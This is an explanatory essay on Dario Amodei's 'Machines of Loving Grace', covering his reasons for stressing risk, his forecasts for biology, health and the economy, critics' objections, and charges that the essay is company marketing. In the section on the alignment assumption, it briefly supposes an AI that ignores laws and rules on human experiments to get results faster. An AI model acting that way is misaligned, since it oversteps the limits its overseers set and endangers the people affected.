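# Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and the case for describing AI's benefits

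## What the essay argues and why Amodei had said little about benefits

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He trained as a biophysicist and moved into AI in 2014 because, as Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he believed AI would eventually speed up medical research more than anything else could. He and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in January 2021, and both he and the company often spoke about the dangers of the technology they were building. In October 2024 he published a long essay about its benefits. *Machines of Loving Grace* sketches what the world might look like after advanced AI arrives "if everything goes right". The title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan about machines that watch over a contented humanity, which some readers take as utopian and others as ironic.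 The essay covers biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

All of this concerns what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has every tool a remote worker has, including the internet, and can spend days or weeks on a task by itself, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He prefers "powerful AI" to the more common term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and full of hype. In 2024 he thought such a system could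 come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he set the timing aside to ask what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrives. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, still used the term, and thought powerful AI likely if the gains from added computing power continued for another year or two.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Amodei largely assumes alignment in the essay, remarking in an aside that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". Upside framing means presenting AI mainly through its possible benefits, and risk framing means presenting it mainly through its possible harms. Anthropic had mostly used risk framing, and Amodei begins by explaining why.

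### Four reasons for talking mostly about risk

Amodei's first reason for having said little about benefits is leverage. He regards the development of AI and many (though "not all") of its benefits as close to inevitable, because powerful market forces drive them, whereas people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. An hour of research or public speaking is therefore more likely to change the outcome if it is spent on the risks. This argument doesn't depend on whether the benefits or the risks are larger. A person could think the benefits enormous and still spend every working day on the risks, which is roughly how Amodei describes himself. He made the same point again in November 2026, when he objected to depicting AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster.

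The leverage argument implies that anyone describing AI's benefits should focus on those that markets will not deliver unaided. The essay does this only in part. Amodei is most confident about new medical technology, where commercial demand is already strong. But he calls his best case on poverty a dream scenario and "not what happens by default", and he sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour democracy or peace. People can influence these outcomes as well as the risks, so the leverage argument is no reason to keep quiet about them.

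Amodei also worries about looking like a propagandist, because an AI company that dwells on AI's benefits can seem to be distracting people from the downsides. He also thinks, as a matter of principle, that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns. Both concerns apply to people with a stake in the product. A malaria researcher with no shares in an AI company could write many of the same paragraphs and mostly escape the objection. Amodei seems to see this, because he proposes that experts in biology, economics, international relations and other fields write a better version together, using his essay as a "starting prompt".

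Amodei also said little about benefits because he wanted to avoid grandiosity. He dislikes how many public figures in AI risk, and many heads of AI companies, talk about the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world single-handedly, or to see practical technological goals in religious terms. In keeping with this, the essay assigns work to governments, philanthropists and health campaigns, and gives "us" only a small role at the end. Its tone fits his warning less well. The last pages call the vision "a thing of transcendent beauty" and predict that many people will be "literally moved to tears" to see it happen. By November 2026 he was speaking on video of "an age of miracles", in remarks quoted in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (Torres, 2026), a hostile newsletter post.

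Amodei's remaining reason is that he wants to avoid associations with science fiction. People who discuss radical AI futures tend to bring in uploaded minds, space exploration and a general cyberpunk mood. He objects that this mood carries unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable, so the result reads like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture" and puts most people off. He doesn't object that these technologies are impossible; he thinks mind uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, and leaves it out because it probably falls outside the five to ten years he considers. The lesson for others is to start from goods that nearly everyone already wants, and to state their assumptions openly.

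But plain language can also carry unstated assumptions. Amodei uses "biological freedom" to mean people's control over their own weight, appearance and reproduction. Torres argues that this is a less strange-sounding name for what transhumanists, who want to use technology to change human nature, call "morphological freedom". Whatever the merits of Torres's wider case against Amodei, the two ideas are similar enough to show that dropping the cyberpunk tone does not by itself make the assumptions explicit. Amodei also breaks his own rule by closing with an Iain M. Banks novel about a far-future society called the Culture. He admits in a footnote that he found it hard to do without science fiction, one of the few sources of expansive thought experiments about the future.

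Of Amodei's four reasons for saying little about benefits, only leverage is a reason to write about risks instead. A careful writer can avoid grandiosity and a science-fiction tone, and whether an essay looks like propaganda depends on who writes it. Amodei can therefore hold all four views and still publish the essay.

### The argument for hope

His positive case takes up a few sentences near the start. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

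1. Most people underestimate how good powerful AI could be, and most people also underestimate how bad the risks could be.
2. The risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally good future.
3. Fear motivates people, but it is not enough without hope.
4. A goal that leaves everyone better off can rally people who otherwise quarrel.
5. A concrete picture of that goal advances discussion more than a hedged, abstract one.

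From these Amodei concludes that it is critical to have an inspiring vision of the future "and not just a plan to fight fires".

Amodei gives Premise 1 the most support, but he supports only half of it. He spends most of the essay estimating how large the benefits could be. He cites no survey of what most people expect, and notes only that thousands of American economists and policy experts debate how to keep Social Security and Medicare solvent, when a much healthier population would transform the problem. He does not argue in this essay that people underestimate the risks.

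Amodei asserts premise 2, but much of what he writes later fits badly with it. Corruption, weak institutions, slow clinical trials and people who refuse effective treatments all stand between humanity and the future he describes, and none of them is a risk of AI in the usual sense. The benefits could also be dangerous themselves. Amodei says in a footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb "without extreme turbulence". The writer Erik Davis (2026) goes much further in a newsletter post also titled *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that a tenfold speed-up in cancer research implies a tenfold speed-up in scams, surveillance and weapons, and that even the good kind of acceleration could undo people's shared sense of reality. Davis says he cannot imagine the benefits winning out, which is weaker than arguing that it is impossible. But Amodei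 himself lists rapid advances in biology among the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 companion essay on risk, which makes it hard to separate the good future from the risks. For instance, efforts to make people smarter might also make them less stable or hungrier for power.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim about what motivates people, which experiments can test, but Amodei asserts it without citing any experiments or historical cases. Even if it is true, it doesn't establish how much to talk about hope versus danger, since a movement could need some hope and still do best by talking about danger nine-tenths of the time.

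Amodei does argue for premise 4, in the closing pages. He reasons that almost everyone agrees children should not die of preventable disease, and that it is a short step from there to believing everyone's children deserve the same protection, and then to working together to provide it. He thinks simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy add up in this way and eventually lead to the rule of law and democracy. This plausibly explains why people might unite behind curing diseases, but it gives less support to his section on governance. There he proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI, uses it to achieve military superiority, and shares the benefits with countries that support its strategy. Rival governments would have to give up competing before they were better off. Amodei grants that his vision "embodies values and political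 choices that not everyone will agree with", which is a large concession if the vision is meant to rally people.

Amodei supports premise 5 only with his opinion and the essay itself as an example. He expects most of the details to prove wrong but hopes to capture the general flavour. People were still arguing about the essay two years later, but that is weak evidence that it advanced the discussion.

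### What others read into it

Amodei does not tell safety researchers in the essay to change their message. He explains his own practice and Anthropic's, and he expects that "we'll probably continue, overall, to talk a lot about risks". His major essays of 2026 do deal mainly with risk and policy, but some of them now begin with the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) opens with the prospect of curing most major diseases and with the death of his father from an illness that became curable a few years later, before turning to the dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and worries about the risks more than Amodei does, finds this habit frustrating. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

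Some readers thought the 2024 essay showed that Amodei had changed his mind. Losey, in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, welcomed it as the work of a cautious, "even gloomy" scientist who now spoke with optimism. Amodei rejects this reading in his first paragraph. He writes that people wrongly infer from his talk of risks that he is a pessimist, and that he works on the risks because they stand in the way of a good future. Davis lists several less friendly interpretations then circulating: the baldest AI hype yet, reassurance for investors tired of Anthropic's hand-wringing, applied science fiction, or something almost as frightening as the usual predictions of doom. Two of those are guesses about motive, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the essay alone.

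In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published fifteen months after the 2024 essay, Amodei looked back on why he had written the earlier piece. He wrote that both AI accelerationists (people who want the technology built as fast as possible) and AI safety advocates had "oddly" failed to give people something inspiring to fight for. This remark is often associated with the 2024 essay but does not appear in it. The closest passage there is his complaint about the tone of people who discuss radical AI futures. The later remark is a broader criticism of both camps, and he gives no examples.

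### The companion essay and its rules for discussing risk

*The Adolescence of Technology* runs to about 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its own technological adolescence. Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI in full, then sets out how he thinks people should talk about risks, much as he had done for benefits. He wants them to avoid "doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty, and intervene "as surgically as possible".

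By doomerism he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more loosely, any "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. In a footnote he calls the rule against it symmetric to his earlier point about grandiosity, because prophecies of salvation and doom are unhelpful for the same reasons. He also repeats his complaint about science fiction. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025–2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

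None of the rules corresponds to the worry about propaganda, although one could have, because talk of danger can also look self-serving. Amodei acknowledged in September 2026 that Anthropic's warnings had led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping regulation to suit the company).

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz rejects the passage on doomerism as a slur against people whom Amodei does not name and whose arguments he does not engage. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and on people's tendency to conclude that warnings were overblown when disaster has not yet struck. He argues that any plain account of what very capable AI would do will sound like science fiction, and that softer terms such as "autonomy risks" give reluctant listeners an excuse not to hear. He grants that worried people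 made mistakes, including the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Neither writer offers evidence that could separate the two explanations of the backlash, and both may well be partly right.

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree less about the other two rules. Acknowledging uncertainty means admitting that AI may advance more slowly than expected, or that some risks may never materialise. Mowshowitz accepts the doubt about speed but thinks the dangers are certain to appear once AI is advanced enough. Amodei argues for surgical intervention because regulation can destroy economic value, can coerce people who may turn out to be right, and often backfires. He thinks governments should pass limited rules while they find out whether the evidence supports stronger ones. Mowshowitz agrees, provided the intervention is still strong enough to work, and adds that Anthropic had used this kind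 of argument against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill he considers remarkably surgical.

Amodei left room to ask for more if the evidence of danger grew stronger, and within the year he did. In January 2026 he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and allowed only for a slight moderation of its pace, which democracies could manage if they denied advanced chips to autocracies. In September, alarmed at how fast AI had advanced since the summer, he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models' capabilities. This call also weakens the leverage argument of 2024, which treated the basic development of AI as inevitable. If people can choose the pace, they have some say over when the benefits arrive, and someone who describes those benefits may influence that choice.

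## How the essay estimates AI's benefits, and what the estimates assume

Amodei attaches numbers and dates to many of his hopes, but admits that his list of cures is "not based on any rigorous methodology". He assumes that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" exists and is aligned. He then asks the same questions about each field: how much extra intelligence would help, what else holds progress back, and which of those obstacles this AI could get around within five to ten years.

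### Marginal returns to intelligence

He borrows the central idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. In the same way, the marginal returns to intelligence are how much faster or better a task gets done when people add more intelligence and change nothing else. A limiting factor is something other than intelligence that caps the speed of progress. Amodei lists five:

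- **Speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even vastly more computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
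- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments are slow to change, and Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Some of these limits weaken over time. A biologist who now waits months for an animal experiment might later get the same answer sooner from a cell-based test that AI helped invent. AI could also help build a bigger accelerator or improve the clinical trial system. Only the limits set by physical laws are permanent. Amodei therefore expects these factors to hold AI back heavily at first and less as the years pass. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

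Amodei's method assumes that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified this assumption, whatever intelligence turns out to be. The objection only somewhat weakens the biology estimate, because Amodei also states it in terms of "a lot more talented, creative researchers", and people can count researchers. It matters more for AI far beyond human ability, where there is no such comparison.

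### Biology and the compressed 21st century

Amodei applies the method most fully to biology, his former field. He imagines AI as a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, runs them through lab robots or human staff, and invents new techniques, rather than as a tool for analysing other people's data.

His estimate rests on a small number of enabling discoveries, mostly tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely. Examples are the gene-editing technique CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a disease. Amodei guesses that biologists make about one such discovery a year, and that together these drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could raise the rate at least tenfold, for these reasons:

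- A tiny number of researchers make most of the discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not luck.
- People could have made many of them years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.
- Many came from scrappy projects that nobody thought promising, not from massively funded ones.
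- Most do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once.

At ten times the usual rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some have to be done in sequence. But he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

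These reasons support the view that talent matters, but the number ten doesn't follow from them. The argument about timing also looks stronger in hindsight than it is, since people forget the promising ideas that came to nothing. And a tenfold rise in discoveries need not mean a tenfold rise in progress. If the discoveries drive half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, the total speeds up only 5.5 times. Amodei gets from tenfold discoveries to tenfold progress by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the discoveries.

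His cancer forecast has a similar gap. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, concludes that ordinary science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and suggests that reductions of 95% or more are possible. But a steady 2% annual fall cuts the death rate by about 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and takes nearly 150 years to reach 95%. To reach 95%, AI would have to do more than speed up a century of progress at this rate. Amodei has some reasons to expect that it will, such as selective drugs that stop tumours early.

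New treatments must also pass clinical trials. Amodei blames much of the trials' slowness on drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks it should have taken about two. If AI produces drugs that work as well as those vaccines, he expects each to take about a year from start to finish, with many going through at once.

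### What a tenfold speed-up requires

The following illustration is not from Amodei's essay. Suppose AI can speed up a share *p* of the time a research project takes, by a factor of *s*, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the steps have to happen one after another, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If *s* is 100, the top of Amodei's range for how much faster than people AI can work, making a project ten times faster requires *p* to be about 0.91. That means only about 9% of the original time can be spent on steps AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for mice to age. If *p* is 0.5, the project goes only about twice as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI would barely improve on that.

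Amodei relies on running many projects in parallel, which lets a field speed up more than its individual projects do. Suppose a field makes one major discovery a year, each after ten years' work, so that ten projects are always under way. AI then halves the time per project, and the field starts ten new projects a year. The new projects produce nothing for five years, then about 50 discoveries in the next five. That is 50 years' worth at the old rate within a decade, which meets the least demanding reading of Amodei's estimate.

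The field would need to run 50 projects at once instead of ten, with enough laboratories, animals and technicians for all of them, and copying an AI model supplies none of those. Parallel work doesn't help where each discovery depends on the one before, so a chain of three would still take 15 years.

### Falling confidence outside biology

Amodei applies the same estimate to neuroscience, where he expects cures for most mental illness and hopes that research on artificial neural networks will help explain real ones. He is less confident about poverty, because human constraints matter more there. He is fairly hopeful about distributing medicine, since top-down campaigns have eradicated smallpox. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

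Amodei's only estimate for the economy is a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He calculates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, growth of 20% gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level of roughly $13,000, and population growth would reduce that figure.

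Amodei gives no multiplier for peace and democracy, because people on every side of a conflict can use AI, and he thinks the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely". He is vaguer still about work. While AI does 90% of a job, he expects people to earn more by doing the other 10%. He expects AI eventually to do nearly everything more cheaply, and he suspects that societies will then need a new economic arrangement that nobody has yet envisioned well. His method has little to offer here, because more intelligence doesn't settle how people should share the wealth.

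### The objection that the estimates are too bold

Biologists who answered Amodei mostly accept that AI will help, but doubt it can do so as quickly as he expects. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty focuses on what slows laboratory work. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in a bacterium, so biologists have to test it. McCarty also doubts that biologists have good enough data to train an AI to use its full intelligence in their field.

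Amodei names the same obstacles as McCarty, so they differ mainly on what comes first. McCarty thinks researchers need better laboratory tools before AI can do its best work, while Amodei expects AI to invent many of those tools. Some improvements look achievable whoever is right. Researchers could, for example, replace the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh species that divides every 9.4 minutes.

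Clinical trials are harder to speed up. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that better-designed drugs would shorten trials to about a year. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Teslo, who has a PhD in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, gives the example of osteoporosis, a bone disease. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it, and 83.7% of final-phase trials succeed, against 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent and unpredictable, so researchers typically have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

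This is a good counterexample to Amodei's explanation of slow trials. A trial of a drug that prevented every fracture would need fewer patients, but researchers would still have to wait for enough fractures in the comparison group. The problem is smaller for many cancers, because doctors can measure results sooner. Regulators could also accept earlier signs of benefit, such as bone density instead of fractures. Teslo favours this, but the effort to qualify bone density for that purpose took 12 years.

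A reader of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's article, replied that Teslo had the wrong kind of AI in mind. An AI smarter than the best researchers might build accurate simulations, or grow individual organs for testing, and learn about drugs far faster than trials allow. Amodei mentions similar possibilities. But somebody would first have to check the simulations against results in people, and Teslo argues that AI developers don't have enough human data even to predict reliably which drugs will work.

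Without such a change, a drug that AI designed in its first year would finish its trials in about the ninth year, since OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. That would leave no time for the "few tries" that Amodei thinks many treatments will need.

Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, adds that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools improved greatly. She notes that the decline seems to have eased in the last decade, and better tools are an imperfect stand-in for more intelligence. Her other example is more relevant to Amodei's belief that people generally get new medicines once companies have developed them. Doctors saved an infant known as "baby KJ" with a gene-editing therapy made for that one child. The scientists know how to do it again, but manufacturing costs, partly due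 to regulation, make it hard to treat the next child.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI objects on economic grounds that research matters less to growth than Amodei and other AI executives assume. It estimates that research and development account for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, so automating ordinary work would add more. It also reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six.

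This matters more for Amodei's hopes for economic growth than for his medical forecasts, because productivity figures leave out most of the value of surviving cancer. He also defines powerful AI as able to direct people and equipment, so it would not be limited to those six tasks. Epoch AI's stronger point is that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's work, it will probably have automated many more routine jobs. The economic upheaval that Amodei leaves to his last section could therefore come before the cures he predicts.

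### The objection that the estimates are too tame

Other readers, many of whom follow AI safety closely, thought Amodei had predicted too little. They asked why AI would stay only somewhat better than the best humans for a decade, when millions of copies could work on improving it. Far more capable AI might multiply the world's energy supply or build machines that run experiments much faster than people can, and so remove the limits his estimates depend on. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, read the essay as a "lower bound" on what people could achieve if they removed the biggest risks.

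Amodei responds in two footnotes to the objection that his predictions are too conservative. In the first, he says that powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI, but he expects this to have a smaller effect than people imagine, because other factors become the main limits as intelligence increases. In the second, he advises anyone who finds his predictions tame to "touch grass", and adds that a tame future is better for society.

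Mowshowitz pointed out that the claim about limiting factors is a forecast, whereas the remark about tameness expresses a preference. Competing companies may go faster than society would like. Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slower pace suggests that he, too, had come to think people must act to make the speed manageable. Whether AI can rapidly improve itself is still disputed, and Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

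Some critics think Amodei's estimate is too bold and others think it is too cautious, but that doesn't make it right. Teslo and the readers who wanted bolder predictions disagree about whether enough intelligence can get around slow experiments and slow institutions, and no AI has yet been capable enough to test this.

### The assumption of alignment

Amodei assumes that AI is aligned, which affects how fast he expects progress to be, as well as how safe. He counts laws and social stability among the limits on AI, because an aligned AI "would not want" to break the law, harm people or disrupt society. An AI that ignored the rules on human experiments might get results sooner.

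Mowshowitz liked the essay overall, but wrote in 2024 that Amodei "assumes a can opener", a reference to the joke about a stranded economist who plans to open tins with an imaginary one. Amodei assumes that alignment will be solved, which Mowshowitz doesn't expect to happen by default. Mowshowitz also complained that Amodei never specifies the solution, so its implied properties change from one passage to the next. Oliver Habryka, another writer on AI safety, made a similar objection, using an analogy that Mowshowitz thought went too far.

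Amodei openly sets the problem aside for this essay, which is reasonable, but the missing details could change his answers. For example, if people keep AI safe by closely checking its work, their checking becomes another limiting factor and biology speeds up less. The details matter even more for governance, since whoever controls the AI may also hold much of the power.

Amodei's account of the benefits is therefore a conditional forecast. He predicts what would follow if people built powerful, aligned AI, but not how likely they are to build it. For example, if there were a 50% chance that they build it and an 80% chance that it then defeats most diseases, the chance of both would be 40%. These numbers are invented, and Amodei doesn't estimate either probability.

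Readers can easily miss the essay's condition that everything goes right. In an enthusiastic review, Losey wrote that Amodei believed many of his visions "could begin to materialize as early as 2026". But Amodei gave 2026 as the earliest date for the AI itself, and thought the full list of cures might take 7 to 12 years from 2024 on an aggressive timeline. Losey's summary confuses the arrival of AI with the arrival of its benefits, and omits the condition. One review can't establish how common the mistake is, but Amodei's wording makes it easier to make. He states the condition at the beginning and end of the essay, but in the middle he writes that people's weight, appearance and reproduction "will be fully under people's control". He could have briefly repeated the condition beside his boldest predictions.

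### Where the predictions stand in late 2026

It is too early to judge the forecasts, which cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, so by his account that period had not begun. People can still check whether AI is approaching the level he assumed and whether medical progress has started to speed up.

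Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain tools for checking proofs by computer, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days.

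Amodei's method implies that the fastest gains should come in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check a proof or test a program without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, and few laws restrict the work. Results in these fields are good evidence that AI is nearing the capability he described, but weak evidence for a tenfold speed-up in biology, where those delays and legal limits still apply.

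AI has produced fewer results in medicine. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last updated in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and some candidates have failed in early trials. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from Takeda, is the closest to approval. It beat a rival drug from Bristol Myers Squibb in a phase 3 trial, as Taylor (2026) reported in *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

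Zasocitinib may be a useful drug, but Amodei's estimate rests on a different kind of advance. Zasocitinib blocks the same protein as its rival, and its designers used tools far weaker than powerful AI. Most drugs now close to approval entered trials years ago, so they are poor evidence of what today's AI can do for medicine. New laboratory techniques don't have to pass clinical trials, so if Amodei is right, the first sign in biology should be a rise in major discoveries to well above one a year.

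## The charge that the essay is hype or company marketing

Amodei worried that an AI company that dwelled on AI's benefits would look like a propagandist, and many readers saw his essay that way. Some critics said he was raising money. People worried about AI risk said he had explained the benefits to the public far more carefully than the dangers. In 2026 an investor made the opposite complaint, that Amodei's gloom was turning people against the whole industry. Evidence that answers one of these complaints may not answer the others.

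### Commercial interest

Anthropic was looking for money when the essay appeared on 11 October 2024. Less than three weeks earlier, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in early talks to raise new funding* (2024) relayed a report that the company had begun talks with investors at a valuation of up to $40 billion. Anthropic was due to present to investors at a private Morgan Stanley conference in October. Amazon invested another $4 billion in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic in Advanced Talks to Raise $2 Billion*.

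*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (The Verge, 2024) called the essay "a pitch for investors". It pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had published a similar vision shortly before his company raised $6.6 billion.

The essay's publication near a funding round is weaker evidence that it was marketing than it may seem. Training AI models costs so much that Anthropic is often raising money, so an essay published in almost any month would have been close to a round. No one has shown that the essay changed an investor's mind. Axios noted that Amodei included "a raft of scholarly caveats" and sounded humble compared with Altman. That is unusual in a pitch, though it may appeal to investors who distrust pitches.

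The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a stronger argument that doesn't depend on any particular funding round. It says the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm that existing systems do. Almost any sacrifice can seem justified for a technology that will supposedly solve everything. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and let AGI solve it. The institute cites Amodei's "geniuses in a datacenter" as part of the mythology around AGI, and complains that nobody explains how the promised transformation would happen. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related case in their book *The AI Con* (2025).

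The complaint about missing explanations is unfair to Amodei's section on biology, where he describes a mechanism in enough detail for biologists to dispute it, but it fits his remarks on work much better. The institute also suggests that if AGI is about to deliver the discoveries Amodei promises, politicians may decide that science no longer needs public money. That conclusion doesn't follow, because faster discovery would need more laboratories, but a politician looking for savings might overlook this.

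Critics in 2024 and 2025 also argued that the technology was too weak to justify the promises. The Verge asked how AI could change the world when it couldn't reliably count the Rs in "strawberry". The AI Now Institute cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This argument is much weaker now because of what AI has since done in mathematics and programming, but the argument about money has become stronger. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026), about 44 times the valuation it had been seeking when Amodei published the essay.

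Anthropic's staff have a large stake too. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, values their options and other equity at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei says all the cofounders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge makes personal greed a less convincing explanation for the essay, but it doesn't remove the wish to see Anthropic win, and the size of the donations will depend on the share price.

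A further difficulty with explaining the essay by commercial interest is that Anthropic also profits from talking about danger. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, describes how its reputation for caution has helped it win large business customers. The AI Now Institute accepts this, and argues that warnings about extinction advertise the power of the product just as promises of cures do. That may be true, but if hope and fear both sell, Amodei had as much commercial reason to write about danger, so commercial interest can't explain why he chose to write about hope in October 2024.

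### Selective disclosure

Some people who worry about AI risk accept that Amodei believes what he wrote but object to what he chose to explain. Shortly after the essay appeared, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, reported that neither "extinction" nor "disempowerment" (humanity's loss of control over its future) appeared anywhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's. Anthropic used the term "catastrophic" risk instead, which can cover anything from $100 million of damage to the death of everyone. OpenAI's site did mention extinction.

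Yet Amodei had now written the general public a long, readable account of AI's benefits. The commenter inferred that he had selected the beliefs that would build a positive story about AI, rather than those that would best help an ordinary person understand the situation. On this view, a reader could believe every sentence of the essay and still be misled about what Amodei expected.

Another commenter replied that Amodei had discussed a threat to humanity's survival or future as a serious possibility in written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023. He had also signed that year's public statement calling reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. *Are you feeling it?*, an article on belief in AGI, recalls that the heads of three leading AI companies signed it. It would be unfair to say that Amodei hid his view. But few members of the public read Senate testimony, and the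 one-sentence statement doesn't explain how AI might kill people, so the complaint about effort and audience mostly stands despite these replies.

An Anthropic employee defended the essay's honesty in the same discussion, saying that as far as they knew, everything in it reflected what Amodei believed, and nothing they had seen inside the company contradicted it. The employee said Amodei had left out the stranger possibilities because he was writing for people new to the subject, and did not consider this dishonest. The employee also gave odds of roughly 30–40% that powerful aligned AI, if built, would lead to technologies such as self-replicating space probes or structures that capture a star's whole energy output within the essay's five to ten years. These comments are good evidence that Amodei was sincere, but also that the public heard a milder range of expectations than some of his staff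 held.

The commenter doubted that Amodei would soon write about existential threats as thoroughly and accessibly as he had about benefits. He did so in *The Adolescence of Technology*, although it took him fifteen months. That essay answers much of the charge, because it is longer than the one on benefits and addresses a similar audience. Mowshowitz's complaint about its softened vocabulary still applies. A question about proportion also remains, since a company communicates through product launches and interviews as well as its chief executive's essays.

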